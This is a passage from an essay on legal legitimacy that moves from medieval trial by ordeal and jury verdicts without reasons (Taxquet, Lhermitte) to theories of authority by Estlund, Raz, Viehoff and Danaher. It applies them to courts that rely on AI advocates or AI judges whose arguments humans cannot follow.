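English records show a similar pattern, though they are sparse. Of the 19 people whose results survive, 17 passed, including all three who carried the iron. Between 1194 and 1208, judges sent all seven women in the records to the hot iron and at least 79 of the 84 men to the cold water. A lean man has about an 80% chance of sinking, which counted as passing, and a lean woman about 40%, so the judges seem to have picked tests that people could pass.

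### Problems with the argument

High pass rates don't show that ordeals cleared the right people. No independent record identifies which of the Várad defendants were guilty, and priests who were merciful, bribed or in the habit of using lukewarm iron would also have passed most people. Leeson replies that a defendant who would have had to bribe the priest would have settled with the accuser instead, and that the lords who owned bishoprics lost income if crime went unpunished. These are reasons to expect some restraint, but they aren't evidence that the verdicts were accurate. In the cold water ordeal, 14 of the 16 English defendants passed, about what one would expect from the buoyancy of lean men with no help from a priest.

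The Várad figures also fit the theory awkwardly. If the sorting worked perfectly, no guilty person took the ordeal, so all 78 people who failed were innocent and the priests condemned them to keep the ordeal credible. Even if every settlement and withdrawal was the right outcome, only 230 of the 308 results were correct, or about 75%. The figure is higher if some of the 78 were guilty people who took the risk, but then the sorting was imperfect.

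The priests in Leeson's model also fail no more people than they must, which in the example above would be 14%, not 37.5%. For 37.5% to be the minimum among defendants who were 90% sure that God decided, settling would have to be about 94% as bad as failing. So either belief was weaker than Leeson supposes or defendants had little to gain by declining the ordeal.

The penalty for declining the ordeal matters especially in serious cases. If confessing to murder brings the same death sentence as failing the ordeal, a guilty defendant has little reason not to attempt it. Baldwin reports that a man accused of murder asked Peter the Chanter whether to submit to the cold water. Peter advised against it, and the man was hanged. The theory works better for disputes the parties could settle between themselves, as they did in 75 of the Várad cases.

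Charlemagne's laws let a Jewish defendant rely on witnesses and an oath instead of an ordeal. This exemption is weaker evidence than it looks that ordeals worked only on believers, because lawmakers might simply have seen no sense in putting a Jew through a Christian mass.

The priest's role is the most serious difficulty. Leeson thinks it makes no difference whether priests believed they were carrying out God's will or knew they were staging the result, provided they acted on what the defendant's choice revealed. But a priest who had spent three days with the accused also had personal impressions, local gossip and perhaps instructions from a lord. He could use his discretion to condemn an innocent person as well as to save one. Ho's notes cite a Jewish chronicler's account of an ordeal in 1171 that Christians rigged in favour of a man who had falsely accused a Jew. In an ordeal run like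 that, officials decided the outcome without giving reasons and could not be blamed for it.

### The ban of 1215

Clerics had criticised ordeals since the ninth century, but the criticism grew stronger in the schools of Bologna and Paris. Peter the Chanter collected stories of false verdicts. In one, Pope Alexander III lost a precious vessel and made a suspect carry the hot iron. The suspect failed and was ordered to pay, but somebody then found the vessel in another man's possession. In another, an English pilgrim came home from Jerusalem without his companion, whose family accused him of murder. He failed the water ordeal and the court hanged him. The companion, who had made a detour to a shrine in Spain, returned soon afterwards.

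The Chanter also pointed out ways to cheat. People could learn to sink by breathing out. If three suspects carried the same iron in turn, the last had the best chance. One father, who had to defend an inheritance through one of his sons, privately tested them all in water and picked one who was sure to win.

He objected in principle that ordeals broke the biblical command not to tempt God, because they demanded a miracle whenever a court needed a verdict. He thought this wrong even if the miracle occurred. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, a meeting of bishops under Pope Innocent III, forbade clergy to bless the iron or the water. Baldwin stresses that it did not directly forbid secular courts to use them. Pope Honorius III removed that ambiguity in 1222.

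Denmark gave up ordeals in 1216, England in 1219 and Scotland in 1230. They lasted longer where priests ignored the ban, as in Hungary, where the Várad register continues for twenty years after the council. Rulers evidently knew how much ordeals depended on the clergy, since Innocent complained before the ban that secular officials were fining priests who refused to give the blessing. The ban was not the only cause of the decline, as some towns had already abandoned ordeals and courts were relying more on inquests and documents. By contrast, duels needed no priest, and although the same council condemned them, they survived in France, Portugal and Hungary into the fifteenth century.

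England replaced the ordeal with trial by jury. On the continent, judges questioned witnesses themselves under rules that defined full proof, normally as two eyewitnesses or a confession. When they had strong suspicion but not full proof, they often used torture to get a confession. Both systems needed a new reason for defendants to accept a human decision in place of God's.

### A gauntlet in King's Bench

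Trial by battle stayed in English law long after the last known fight, in the fifteenth century. In 1817 a jury acquitted Abraham Thornton of murdering Mary Ashford, whose body had turned up in a flooded pit near Birmingham after she left a dance with him. Her brother William then used an almost forgotten procedure, the appeal of murder, which let a victim's heir prosecute a second time. Thornton threw down a gauntlet in the Court of King's Bench and offered to prove his innocence by fighting.

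In *Ashford v Thornton* (1818) the judges held that Thornton, who was accused of murder, had the right to trial by battle, since Parliament had never abolished it and the evidence against him was not strong enough to rule it out. William Ashford, who was much smaller, declined to fight, and Thornton went free. Parliament abolished both private appeals of murder and trial by battle in 1819. At the time of the case, trial by battle was still legally valid, but people no longer shared the belief that had once made its verdicts acceptable.

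### Belief in the source

People accepted ordeals because they believed the verdicts came from God, and the verdicts lost their standing when the Church withdrew its support for that belief. Nobody had measured how accurate they were. The Chanter told vivid stories of mistaken verdicts, but believers had long had ways to explain errors away, and his main objection would have applied even to an ordeal that never erred. Leeson may be right that ordeals were fairly accurate, in which case the council ended an accurate method on theological grounds. Otherwise, people had accepted an inaccurate method for centuries.

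A court that accepts an unexplained answer from an AI system is in a similar position if it relies only on the system's reputation. A scandal about the company behind the system could destroy public acceptance of the verdicts even if the system was as accurate as before, and a good reputation could preserve acceptance after the system became less accurate.

The comparison fails because people can test an AI system. They can give it thousands of cases with known answers, count its mistakes and test it again after every change. A medieval bishop could have handed the hot iron to people he knew to be innocent, but that would have been tempting God, and a burn could always be blamed on some other sin. If Leeson is right, publishing how ordeals worked would also have ruined them, because the guilty would have stopped declining them. Openness would have the opposite effect on an AI system, since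 its score on old cases does not depend on whether the parties believe in it.

Testing helps less with the kind of case that went to ordeal. Courts reserved ordeals for questions they could not answer otherwise, which is one reason so few supposed murder victims turned up alive and proved a verdict wrong. If courts use AI for disputes that nobody can resolve by other means, its record on resolved disputes is a good guide only if the two kinds of dispute are alike. The unresolved ones may be unresolved because they are harder.

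## Jury verdicts without reasons: Taxquet v Belgium

When the jury replaced the ordeal in England, courts went on announcing results without explaining them. Jurors in England still say only "guilty" or "not guilty", and they commit a crime if they later reveal what they said to each other. A verdict given without reasons is called an unreasoned verdict. Because jurors give their own judgment rather than God's, the people they convict may fairly ask what persuaded them. In Taxquet v Belgium (2010), the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that European states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights, had to decide whether Belgium could imprison a man for twenty years without telling him why the jury had found him guilty.

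### Four answers

In July 1991 gunmen in Liège killed the Belgian politician André Cools and wounded his partner. Richard Taxquet and seven others stood trial for the attack in 2003, before an assize court of three judges and twelve jurors. The European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010) that an anonymous informer had given the police a secondhand claim that Taxquet pressed for Cools to be killed before the summer holidays, because Cools was promising to make disclosures after them. The assize court held that the tip was not evidence and refused to have the informer questioned.

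The trial lasted more than two months, and at the end the presiding judge gave the jury 32 questions, four of them about Taxquet. These asked whether he was guilty of killing Cools, whether the killing was premeditated, and the same about the attempted killing of Cools's partner. The jury answered "yes" to all four. The questions about guilt listed every way of taking part in a crime under Belgian law, from committing it in person to inciting it in print, but did not ask which of these Taxquet had done.

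Before the jurors deliberated, their foreman read them an instruction that was also posted in large type in the deliberation room. Under it, they did not have to explain how they reached their conclusion, and their whole duty was to answer the question "Are you inwardly convinced?"

In 2006 one of Taxquet's co-defendants said on Belgian television that he had been the informer, that he had acted as a go-between for another co-defendant, and that the state had paid him about €74,000. Investigators had told the assize court that the informer was not one of the defendants. The jury may have ignored the tip, as it should have, or convicted Taxquet because of it. The judges in Strasbourg said they could not find out which without reasons for the verdict.

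### What Taxquet and four governments argued

Taxquet relied on Article 6 of the Convention, which guarantees a fair hearing. He argued that courts generally have to give reasons, and that it would be illogical to ask less of them in the cases with the heaviest sentences. An accused person has a right to know the cause of the accusation, and he thought this right should extend to the cause of the conviction. He added that having to write reasons removes emotion from a decision, and that an appeal court cannot review reasoning that isn't written down.

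The Belgian government answered that jurors come from the people and represent them, which gives the jury its own legitimacy. It also argued that jurors could reason their way to a verdict without stating their reasons, and that a defendant who had sat through the trial could reconstruct that reasoning.

Three other governments intervened because their own juries were also at risk. The British government said that in England the judge sums up the evidence, explains the law and sets out the chain of reasoning the jury should follow, and that jurors can send written questions. The Irish government said that defendants and human rights advocates in Ireland wanted to keep jury trial as it was, and that requiring jurors to give reasons would change its essence, because the lack of reasons is closely connected to the secrecy of deliberations. The French government warned the Court against taking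 the place of national parliaments, and pointed out that the French parliament had never adopted proposals for reasoned jury verdicts.

### How the Court reasoned

The judges accepted that states may choose their own systems of criminal justice, including trial by jury. Earlier rulings had also upheld unreasoned verdicts, so the absence of reasons could not by itself make a trial unfair. The judges asked whether the proceedings as a whole had been fair. But they held that, for a trial to be fair, "the accused, and indeed the public, must be able to understand the verdict", which they called a vital safeguard against arbitrariness.

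When professional judges decide a case, the accused comes to understand the verdict mainly through their written reasons. Reasons also show the parties that the court has heard them, which makes them more willing to accept the result, and they require judges to rely on objective arguments. Judges need not answer every point, but it must be clear that they dealt with the essential issues.

The European Court of Human Rights named several safeguards that can make up for a jury's missing reasons. The accused can learn from the presiding judge's directions what the jurors had to believe to convict. Precise questions to the jury leave fewer accounts of the events that fit its answers. An appeal may let other judges examine whether the evidence could support the verdict.

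Taxquet had little of this. The indictment described the police investigation and his co-defendants' contradictory statements but did not identify the evidence against him, and in any case it came before the trial. The jury was asked the same questions about every defendant. From its answers he could not work out which evidence it had relied on, what part it thought he had played, or why two of the others had received lighter sentences. Belgian law allowed an appeal only on points of law. All seventeen judges found that the trial had been unfair. They awarded Taxquet €4,000 and noted that he could ask the Belgian courts to reopen his case.

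They contrasted his case with that of Maurice Papon, the French wartime official whom a Bordeaux jury convicted in 1998 of complicity in crimes against humanity. That jury had answered 768 questions, and the Court had earlier held that their precision made up for the absence of reasons. The content of the questions matters more than their number. Four could have been enough for Taxquet if one had been, say, whether he gave a named man money to hire the killers.

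Even Papon, though, received only a list of findings. From it he could see the steps in the jury's conclusion, but not why the jurors believed one witness and rejected another. So Article 6 guarantees a person convicted by a jury only a fairly limited understanding of the verdict.

### Lhermitte and the unanimous psychiatrists

Six years later the same court held that very little explanation was enough in the case of Geneviève Lhermitte. In February 2007 she killed her five children, aged three to fourteen, then tried to kill herself and telephoned for help. Nobody disputed this, so the trial was about whether she had been able to control her actions. Under Belgian law, a person who cannot control their actions because of a mental disorder commits no offence.

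The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016) reports that a panel of three psychiatrists found in 2007 that anxiety and depression had profoundly impaired Lhermitte's judgment without destroying it. During her trial in December 2008, her own psychiatrist produced two letters she had written to him in the fifteen days before the killings. In the second, she described suicidal thoughts and said she would take her children with her. The presiding judge asked the panel to look again, and all three now thought that a severe mental disturbance had made her incapable of controlling her actions. Three days after they told the court this, the jury found her guilty of premeditated murder, and she received a life sentence.

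The jurors did not explain why they rejected the new report. But Belgian courts did have to give reasons for a sentence, and the judges and jurors agreed on those reasons together. They wrote that Lhermitte had decided to use extreme violence and had done so in cold blood. Belgium's highest court, the Court of Cassation, treated this as the jury's reason for holding her responsible.

The Grand Chamber found the trial fair by ten votes to seven. The majority reasoned that the jury could not have found her guilty without thinking her responsible for her actions, so she could not say that she did not understand its position. Her state of mind had been central to the whole trial, and the trial court gave reasons for the sentence on the day of the verdict. The psychiatrists had described their conclusions as an informed opinion, not a scientific truth.

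The dissenters, who included the Court's president, Guido Raimondi, said that Lhermitte was entitled to know why the jury had set aside a unanimous report on the decisive question. The reasons for the sentence dealt with a different issue, and the judges who helped to write them had not attended the deliberations on guilt. The Belgian government suggested that the 2007 report had probably convinced the jurors before the psychiatrists changed their minds. The dissenters thought this likely enough, but replied that "'to imagine' is almost the opposite of 'to state reasons'".

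The dissenters have the stronger argument. The majority's first argument shows that Lhermitte knew what the jury had decided, but not that she knew why. Its reliance on the sentencing reasons is more serious, since jurors helped produce them, but those reasons do not rebut the psychiatrists' evidence. The second report described a state in which she could still carry out practical actions while losing reflective awareness. One would expect methodical killing from someone in that state, so her cold-bloodedness does not refute the diagnosis. The jury may have had a good answer to this, but neither she nor the public ever learned what it was.

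### Reasons arrive in Belgium and France

By then Belgium had changed its law. A smaller panel of the Strasbourg court had already ruled for Taxquet in January 2009, and that May the Court of Cassation quashed a murder conviction because the jury had given no reasons. An Act of December 2009 required judges and jurors to retire together after the verdict and write down the main reasons for it. Sverre Erik Jebens, the Norwegian judge in *Taxquet*, doubted that this would help, because judges who had missed the deliberations might not know what had persuaded the jury. A 2016 law partly meets that objection, since judges now join the jury's deliberations on guilt, although only the jurors vote.

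France also changed its rules, although its government had defended unreasoned verdicts in Strasbourg. In August 2011 the French Parliament passed a law requiring a judge to state the main evidence that led to a conviction. In *Matis v. France* (2015) the Court accepted a single page of bullet points as sufficient. Meanwhile it ruled against France in three cases and against Belgium in nine, all arising from trials under the old rules. British juries were not affected, and in 2011 the Court rejected a complaint about a Scottish conviction in *Judge v. the United Kingdom*.

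### Why keep jurors silent?

The Irish government argued mainly that secrecy lets jurors speak candidly. Jurors who know that nobody will repeat their words can admit doubts, change their minds and say unpopular things about the evidence. Secrecy also protects them from reprisals by a defendant's friends or the state, because it is harder to punish jurors for their reasoning if nobody knows what it was. In 1670 an English judge fined the jurors who had refused to convict the Quaker William Penn, and one of them, Edward Bushell, went to prison until a higher court freed him.

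Finality is another benefit of unreasoned verdicts. A losing party can dispute a written judgment for years, but an unreasoned verdict offers much less to attack. English judges have protected this finality even at the risk of letting an unfair verdict stand. In *R v Mirza* (2004) the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, refused to consider a juror's letter alleging that other jurors had held the defendant's use of an interpreter against him.

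These arguments justify keeping secret who said what in the jury room. They don't obviously justify giving no reasons at all, because a jury can explain its verdict without revealing who said what. In Spain, jurors list the facts they find proved and not proved and add a short statement of the evidence they relied on. The canton of Geneva also made its juries give reasons, after Switzerland's Federal Court held in 1991 that "yes" and "no" were not enough.

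The argument from democracy implies that jurors, like voters, owe nobody an explanation. Belgium's constitution of 1831 treated the jury as a symbol of the people's sovereignty. Fuller's comparison of voters and litigants counts against this view, because defendants take part by offering evidence and argument, and they need some sign that these made a difference. Taxquet's twelve jurors were also a very small sample of the Belgian people, and no other Belgians heard the evidence as they did.

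Secrecy can also hide reasons that no court would accept. In *R v Young*, an English murder case of the mid-1990s, some jurors staying overnight in a hotel used a Ouija board to ask one of the victims who had killed him. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. It could inquire only because the jurors had done this in the hotel and not in the jury room.

*The Evidence or the Event?* (1985), by the American law professor Charles Nesson, defends the silent jury while explaining why courts refuse to decide some cases on probability alone. Suppose a bus forces a driver off the road at night, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that one company runs 80% of the buses there. It is more likely than not that the company is responsible, which is normally all a civil claimant has to show, yet judges tend to throw such cases out. Nesson argued that courts need verdicts the public can accept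 as statements about what happened. Everyone can see that a verdict against the bus company would be based only on the figures. If the jury has heard witnesses, however, outsiders who did not see them testify can defer to it and accept as fact that the company's bus did it. People then learn from the verdict not to drive others off the road. If they saw it as a judgment about the evidence, they might conclude that they need only avoid getting caught.

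On this view, unreasoned verdicts are accepted partly because nobody can examine the reasoning behind them. But Nesson's argument concerns perceived legitimacy, which a verdict can have without deserving it. The first conviction in *Young* was acceptable as an account of what happened until the story of the Ouija board came out, and people once accepted the results of ordeals in the same way.

### The Courts and Tribunals Bill

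In 2026 the British government proposed to let judges decide many more criminal cases in England and Wales without a jury. Although the aim was to shorten the queue for trial in the Crown Court, which hears the more serious cases, the change would also mean that more convicted defendants were given reasons, because judges who convict without a jury must give them. The original Courts and Tribunals Bill would have ended jury trial for defendants charged with moderately serious offences unless the likely sentence was more than three years, according to the Criminal Bar Association's *The CBAs Nutshell Guide to the Courts and Tribunals Bill 2026* (2026).

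Reasons came up in the debate mainly as a possible cause of delay. The opposition spokesman Kieran Mullan backed an amendment, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 5*, to postpone the change until ministers had evidence of how long judges would take to issue judgments after a conviction.

On 4 October 2026 the government abandoned the general plan and kept judge-only trials just for technical and lengthy fraud and financial cases, as the Ministry of Justice announced in *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). It said judge-only trials would spare jurors the burden of cases that last for months. The Crown Court then had a record backlog of nearly 81,000 cases. In early December the Bill was not yet law. The House of Lords had debated it at report stage on 1 December but had not yet given it a third reading, according to the UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026).

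Had the original plan passed, a defendant facing two years in prison would have received written reasons, while one facing life for murder would still have received a verdict without them. Taxquet had called this arrangement illogical, and it is hard to disagree, though a murder defendant might reasonably prefer twelve jurors who give no reasons to a single judge who does. The surviving clause is better matched to the need for reasons, because in a long fraud trial a defendant would have the most trouble guessing what a jury had made of the evidence.

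### Unstated reasons and reasons nobody can grasp

Taxquet complained that the jurors had not told him their reasons, not that he would have been unable to understand them. He had listened to witnesses in open court for two months, and he, his lawyer or a newspaper reader could have understood any account of events on which the jury convicted him if a juror had explained it. In the patent case, by contrast, the loser can read all 4,000 steps of the AI advocate's argument but does not understand why the conclusion follows, and the judge is no better able to explain it.

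The safeguards that make jury verdicts without reasons acceptable were designed to help people guess at ordinary reasons, and some carry over to AI arguments better than others. A judge can still state the legal test, such as whether the invention would have been obvious to a skilled engineer. An appeal would help less, because the appeal judges would face the same 4,000 steps. Precise questions are the most promising safeguard. The court could require the side with the AI advocate to reduce its argument to findings that a person can understand and dispute, for instance that an older device already cooled the liquid in the same way. If forty such findings were enough to support the ruling, the loser would be about as well off as Papon. If the argument could not be reduced, the loser would know only the result and the length of the argument, and the condition laid down in *Taxquet* would not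 be met.

A court could avoid this conclusion by following the *Lhermitte* majority. The judge could explain that she accepted one side's argument because it survived her checks and the other side's scrutiny, and the loser would understand her position. Article 6 also requires less where the stakes are lower, and a patent suit does not end in prison. But *Lhermitte* concerned jurors, who need not write reasons. The European Court of Human Rights expects professional judges to show that they have addressed the essential issues, and reporting that nobody found a mistake does not address whether the invention was new.

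If courts gave such cases to juries, as American courts often do with patent suits, the jurors would not have to explain the winning argument, and nobody would find out whether they had followed it. People tolerate juries that give no reasons because they assume the jurors had reasons that a person could have stated. With an AI advocate in court, that assumption might be false, and nobody could tell from the verdict.

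## Whether knowing better gives authority: Estlund's argument from the jury

Estlund bases a theory of political authority on the fact that a jury that gives no reasons can still bind people who know it is wrong. If the theory is right, the ruling in the patent case might bind the loser even though nobody can show that it is correct. But Estlund also warns against obeying anyone merely because they know better, and the judge in that case seems to come close to obeying someone for that reason.

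### The jailer and the avenger

Suppose a jury convicts a man of murder after a careful trial, and his jailer comes to believe that he is innocent. She can tell his lawyer what she knows or petition for a pardon, but most people think it would be wrong for her to unlock the cell. If the jury had acquitted him, it would have been wrong for the victim's brother to kill him, even if he was the murderer. These duties cannot depend on the jury being right. If they did, verdicts could not settle cases, because jailers and grieving relatives would have to judge every case again for themselves and act on their own conclusions.

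But nobody would have these duties if the jury drew lots. They arise because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make a court more likely to convict the guilty than the innocent. Under Estlund's view, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, a decision binds people because of the procedure that produced it, and the procedure can bind them partly because it tends to reach the right decision and people can see that it does.

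The verdict gives the loser a moral reason to comply even if he doesn't believe it. A defendant who knows what he did can go on thinking the jury wrong. The procedure also needs only modest accuracy. If only correct verdicts had authority, courts would have to be right nearly always for nearly all their verdicts to have it. On Estlund's view, a procedure with some real tendency to be right gives authority to its mistakes too, within limits that he does not fix. In his example, a tax law overcharges him after Parliament has debated it properly but answered his objections badly. He still owes the money, provided that the tax leaves him enough for a decent life.

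### Why not toss a coin?

Estlund's coin flip example counts against the simpler view that verdicts bind because the procedure is fair. A coin flip is as fair between the two sides as any trial, and it costs almost nothing.

In *On Christiano's The Constitution of Equality* (2009), Estlund explains how disagreement can lead people to decide by coin flip. If they agree on the right answer, they act on it. If they agree only on who is most likely to find it, they put that person in charge. If they disagree about that too, they may still agree to satisfy as many people as possible, and so take a vote. If they disagree even about this, they can only choose at random. Each step avoids favouring anyone on a disputed matter, but gives up something people care about. Estlund concludes that procedural fairness has a "thin and only occasional value". Parents who pay their own child's tuition fees instead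 of drawing a name from a hat have not used a fair procedure, but they have done nothing wrong.

The philosopher Tom Christiano, whose book Estlund was discussing, replied that a fair procedure takes account of people's relevant features, whereas a coin toss does not. Estlund answers that this brings back a concern for good results, because a procedure that attends to relevant features is designed to give people their due. His answer is less effective against Solum, who thinks that people would want a hearing even if it made no difference to accuracy. Someone who agrees with Solum can reject the coin toss because it gives nobody a hearing, without appealing to accuracy. Estlund's argument therefore shows that fairness between the sides is not enough to make a verdict binding, but it doesn't show that accuracy is the only thing missing.

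### Acceptable to whom?

Estlund argues that even if accuracy matters, it doesn't follow that the most accurate people should decide. He relies on an acceptability requirement adapted from Rawls, that a justification for coercing people must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Not every point of view qualifies, since otherwise a single Nazi could veto any system of law. But a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope had a direct line to God, Estlund thinks, the state could not justify coercing atheists by appeal to Catholic doctrine. And anyone who thinks that those who know the truth should rule must accept that believers in another religion should rule over them if that religion is the true one.

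Estlund uses the same requirement against giving extra votes to the educated. American college graduates were once overwhelmingly white, male, wealthy and Christian, and a reasonable person might suspect that such a group has blind spots that cancel out the benefit of its education. He lets this objection count even if nobody can identify the blind spots. He points to the literacy tests that American officials once used to keep black people from voting. He argues that even a literacy test with no detectable racial effect would leave a reasonable worry that literacy is correlated with some other bias. A jury drawn from the whole population avoids the problem because nobody has to claim that its members are wiser than anyone else.

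Professional judges fit the theory less well. The judge in the patent case is highly educated and belongs to a small profession, so Estlund's objection to rule by the educated seems to apply to her. He could answer that people need only accept the procedure of the elected legislature, which made the laws under which she holds office and can change them. Some answer like this must be right if judges have any authority. But a legislature could appoint an AI system as a judge in the same way, so the acceptability requirement might not rule out AI judges.

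### Consent that it would be wrong to refuse

Estlund must still explain why an accurate and acceptable procedure gives anyone a duty to obey. Most people have never agreed to obey the courts. John Locke held that people consent to a state by enjoying its benefits, but Estlund objects that nobody can consent without realising it.

Estlund's alternative is normative consent, the idea that you are under someone's authority if it would be wrong for you not to agree to it. Suppose that your neighbour has helped you all year and now badly needs you to work under her direction for an afternoon, clearing out her garage. If it would be wrong to refuse, he thinks that refusing does not free you from the duty to follow her instructions. Normative consent creates a duty to obey but does not permit anyone to use force, so your neighbour may not drag you into the garage.

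Estlund (2009) argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that a world without public criminal justice would be a humanitarian disaster on the scale of world poverty, and that everyone has some duty to help prevent such disasters. He adds that people's commitment to obeying their local courts is valuable in itself, rather as spouses' commitment to each other is. He concludes that anyone offered the chance to accept the authority of a decent jury system would be wrong to refuse, provided the system is reasonably accurate and its accuracy is recognisable from all qualified points of view.

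Gopal Sreenivasan objected that the imaginary offer is unnecessary, because any facts that would make refusing it wrong may create the duty directly. In *Reply to Commentators*, Estlund (2009) answers that nobody has worked out such a direct account, and that his own connects authority to the will of the person under it. That connection is rather weak, since a losing litigant is unlikely to be moved by an offer that nobody made. But the dispute makes little difference for courts. With or without consent, people have the duty only if the court system is worth committing to, and the permission to enforce verdicts with bailiffs needs a separate justification.

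### The doctor and the boss

A patient whose doctor recommends surgery usually has good reason to agree. But if the patient refuses, even foolishly, the doctor may not operate, because the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from medical knowledge. Estlund's challenge to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and he calls inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy.

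In the patent case, the losing party owes obedience to the judge, not to the AI advocate, which nobody has given any authority. The judge's authority comes from her office, and she would have just as much if she knew less engineering. But she rules as the AI advocate argued, and she cannot explain in her own words why its argument is right.

One defense of the judge is that she has taken advice and the authority is still hers. Judges have always ruled as one of the lawyers urged, and nobody thinks that the winning lawyer governs the loser. The judge decides which legal questions matter, tests some of the steps and listens to the other side. If the opponent shows that step 2,311 assumes what it is supposed to prove, she can reject the whole argument, whereas a boss's order usually still binds employees who have found a flaw in the boss's reasons.

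The reply is that her freedom to reject the argument means little if she has no grounds for rejecting it. The patient can refuse surgery for a bad reason or for none, but a judge has to explain her decision. This judge cannot name a faulty step, so she is less free than the patient to turn down the expert. If any judge in her position would have to rule for the AI advocate whenever its argument survived, the advocate determines the content of the decision and the judge only formally approves it.

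Which side is right depends partly on the rules of proof. The law could let her hold that a party has not met its burden of proof if the court cannot follow the proof. Then she could rule against the AI advocate without finding a mistake, and a decision in its favour would be her own judgment that it had explained enough. Some parties with sound arguments would lose under this rule. But without it, or something that gives her a similar choice, it is hard to answer the charge that her office only hides the fallacy.

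### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz thought that knowing better sometimes does give authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer is the service conception of authority, on which an authority earns obedience by helping the people who obey.

*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) illustrates Raz's account of authority with a yacht club board that bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member has her own reasons to want the club to run well. If the board is better placed to judge what that takes, she will act on those reasons more successfully by following its rules than by working everything out herself. Under Raz's normal justification thesis, this supports the board's authority over her. His independence condition also requires that getting the matter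 right be more important than deciding for oneself. Water toys meet this condition, while the choice of a spouse presumably does not.

The rule then replaces the member's own reasons about water toys instead of being weighed alongside them. Raz compares it to a judgment that settles a dispute between two parties. The judge has already weighed their arguments, and they may not weigh them again themselves.

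This gives a philosophical basis to Volokh's view that we should judge AI judges by their output. Companies have reasons to respect valid patents and are free to ignore invalid ones. If a neutral AI system could tell the two apart more often than they could, Raz's thesis would seem to favour following its rulings. But an AI advocate would have argued the opposite if the other company had hired it, so the judge can infer little from its skill about which side is right. Only the whole procedure, in which two advocates attack each other's arguments and a judge tests them, could perform the service Raz has in mind.

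In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall argues that the service conception offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. For example, you would probably be richer if you did whatever a friend who understands pensions said, but she has no standing to order you to, or to call you disobedient if you don't, whereas courts claim the standing to do both. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's thesis also fails to capture the conditions under which democratic authorities are legitimate.

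Placani's criticism concerns Raz's further condition that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. They often can't tell whether following it has improved their decisions, because it is vague what the right decision would have been. They also can't always weigh the value of deciding correctly against the value of deciding for themselves. Placani argues that, at most, they have reason to act as if the authority were legitimate. That describes the patent judge fairly well if she accepts the argument for the purposes of her ruling without being in a position to believe it.

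### Finding the expert

In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) uses an idea close to Raz's to argue against rule by experts. He imagines that a passenger on a plane has a heart attack. A doctor on board cannot perform the resuscitation but can tell you how. You have a duty to try to save the passenger, and you will do it better by obeying the doctor, so you ought to obey.

The doctor's authority can make up for your ignorance of medicine only if you are better at recognising a doctor than at treating heart attacks. If every passenger claimed to be a doctor and gave different instructions, you still wouldn't know what to do. Deference works only if picking the expert is easier than answering the original question, which Viehoff calls the identifiability condition.

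How good at picking does one have to be? Suppose that a judge would decide a certain kind of patent dispute correctly 60% of the time on her own. Two AI systems give her opposite answers, and in disagreements like this the better system is right nine times in ten. If she picks the better system with probability *q*, she is right with probability

0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.8*q*.

This is above 60% only if *q* is above 62.5%. She has to be slightly better at choosing between the systems than at choosing between the parties, to make up for the better system's occasional mistakes. If the systems usually agreed and were both more accurate than she is, she could follow either and easily meet the condition. But in a lawsuit the experts usually work for the parties and disagree on the points that matter, so deciding which one to believe may be the same task as deciding the case.

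People can often recognise skill that they lack. Viehoff cannot make shoes, but he can tell whether a pair fits, and people with different ideas about medicine can see that one doctor's patients recover more often than another's. He thinks moral questions are different, because people can judge someone else's moral record only by their own moral judgment. In a divided society people would therefore pick out different moral experts, and none of those experts could claim authority over everyone.

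In a patent suit, someone can build an older device to see whether it cools the liquid, just as a person can try on the shoe, but no such test settles whether the invention was obvious. Viehoff's argument is mainly about moral and political expertise, and he allows that a government's chief scientist might have authority over how to prevent infection once a democratic law has made prevention a duty. So the argument is a stronger objection to deferring to an AI system about how long a prison sentence should be than to deferring to one about how a cooling system works.

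He also separates the claim that people must obey experts because they are experts from the claim that experts should hold office. A country can choose engineers as patent judges because they make fewer mistakes. The losing parties must then obey them because they are judges, and would have the same duty if someone less knowledgeable had the job.

### Danaher on rule by algorithm

The philosopher John Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, extended Estlund's worry about experts to software. "Algocracy" is his term, borrowed from sociology, for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within it. He separates two complaints about such systems. One is that they collect data about people secretly, which is a matter of privacy. The other is that nobody can understand how they work, and Danaher thinks this damages their legitimacy.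 His argument has two premises:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.

Danaher concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so a book may sit next to a frying pan. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. He fears that public decisions could gradually go the same way as useful systems are adopted one by one.

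Danaher argues that when a decision is coercive, respecting people as equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors that led to it. They do not need every detail, but they need more than the system's purpose. For example, it is not enough for taxpayers to know that a program picks out likely tax evaders if they don't know which factors it uses. In the patent case, "the argument survived testing" looks like the kind of rough description he thinks is too little.

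Yet he doesn't want to abolish the systems. They can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and designers might be able to make them less biased than officials. Human review of the results would help only if the reviewers could understand them, and perhaps only specialists could, which would put the public back under an elite. He also considers giving everyone an AI assistant to explain the other systems. His evidence against this comes from chess played by human-computer teams, where a top-ranked player could handicap the team by tending to overrule the computer. A judge with her own AI assistant might similarly become more accurate by deferring to it, without understanding more.

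*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of officials' duties to the public or of the public's rights. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so standards developed for human rulers may not apply to them. This reply has some force against Danaher's general claim, but it helps little in the patent case, because the judge is a human official who owes the loser reasons and cannot give them when the argument is opaque to her.

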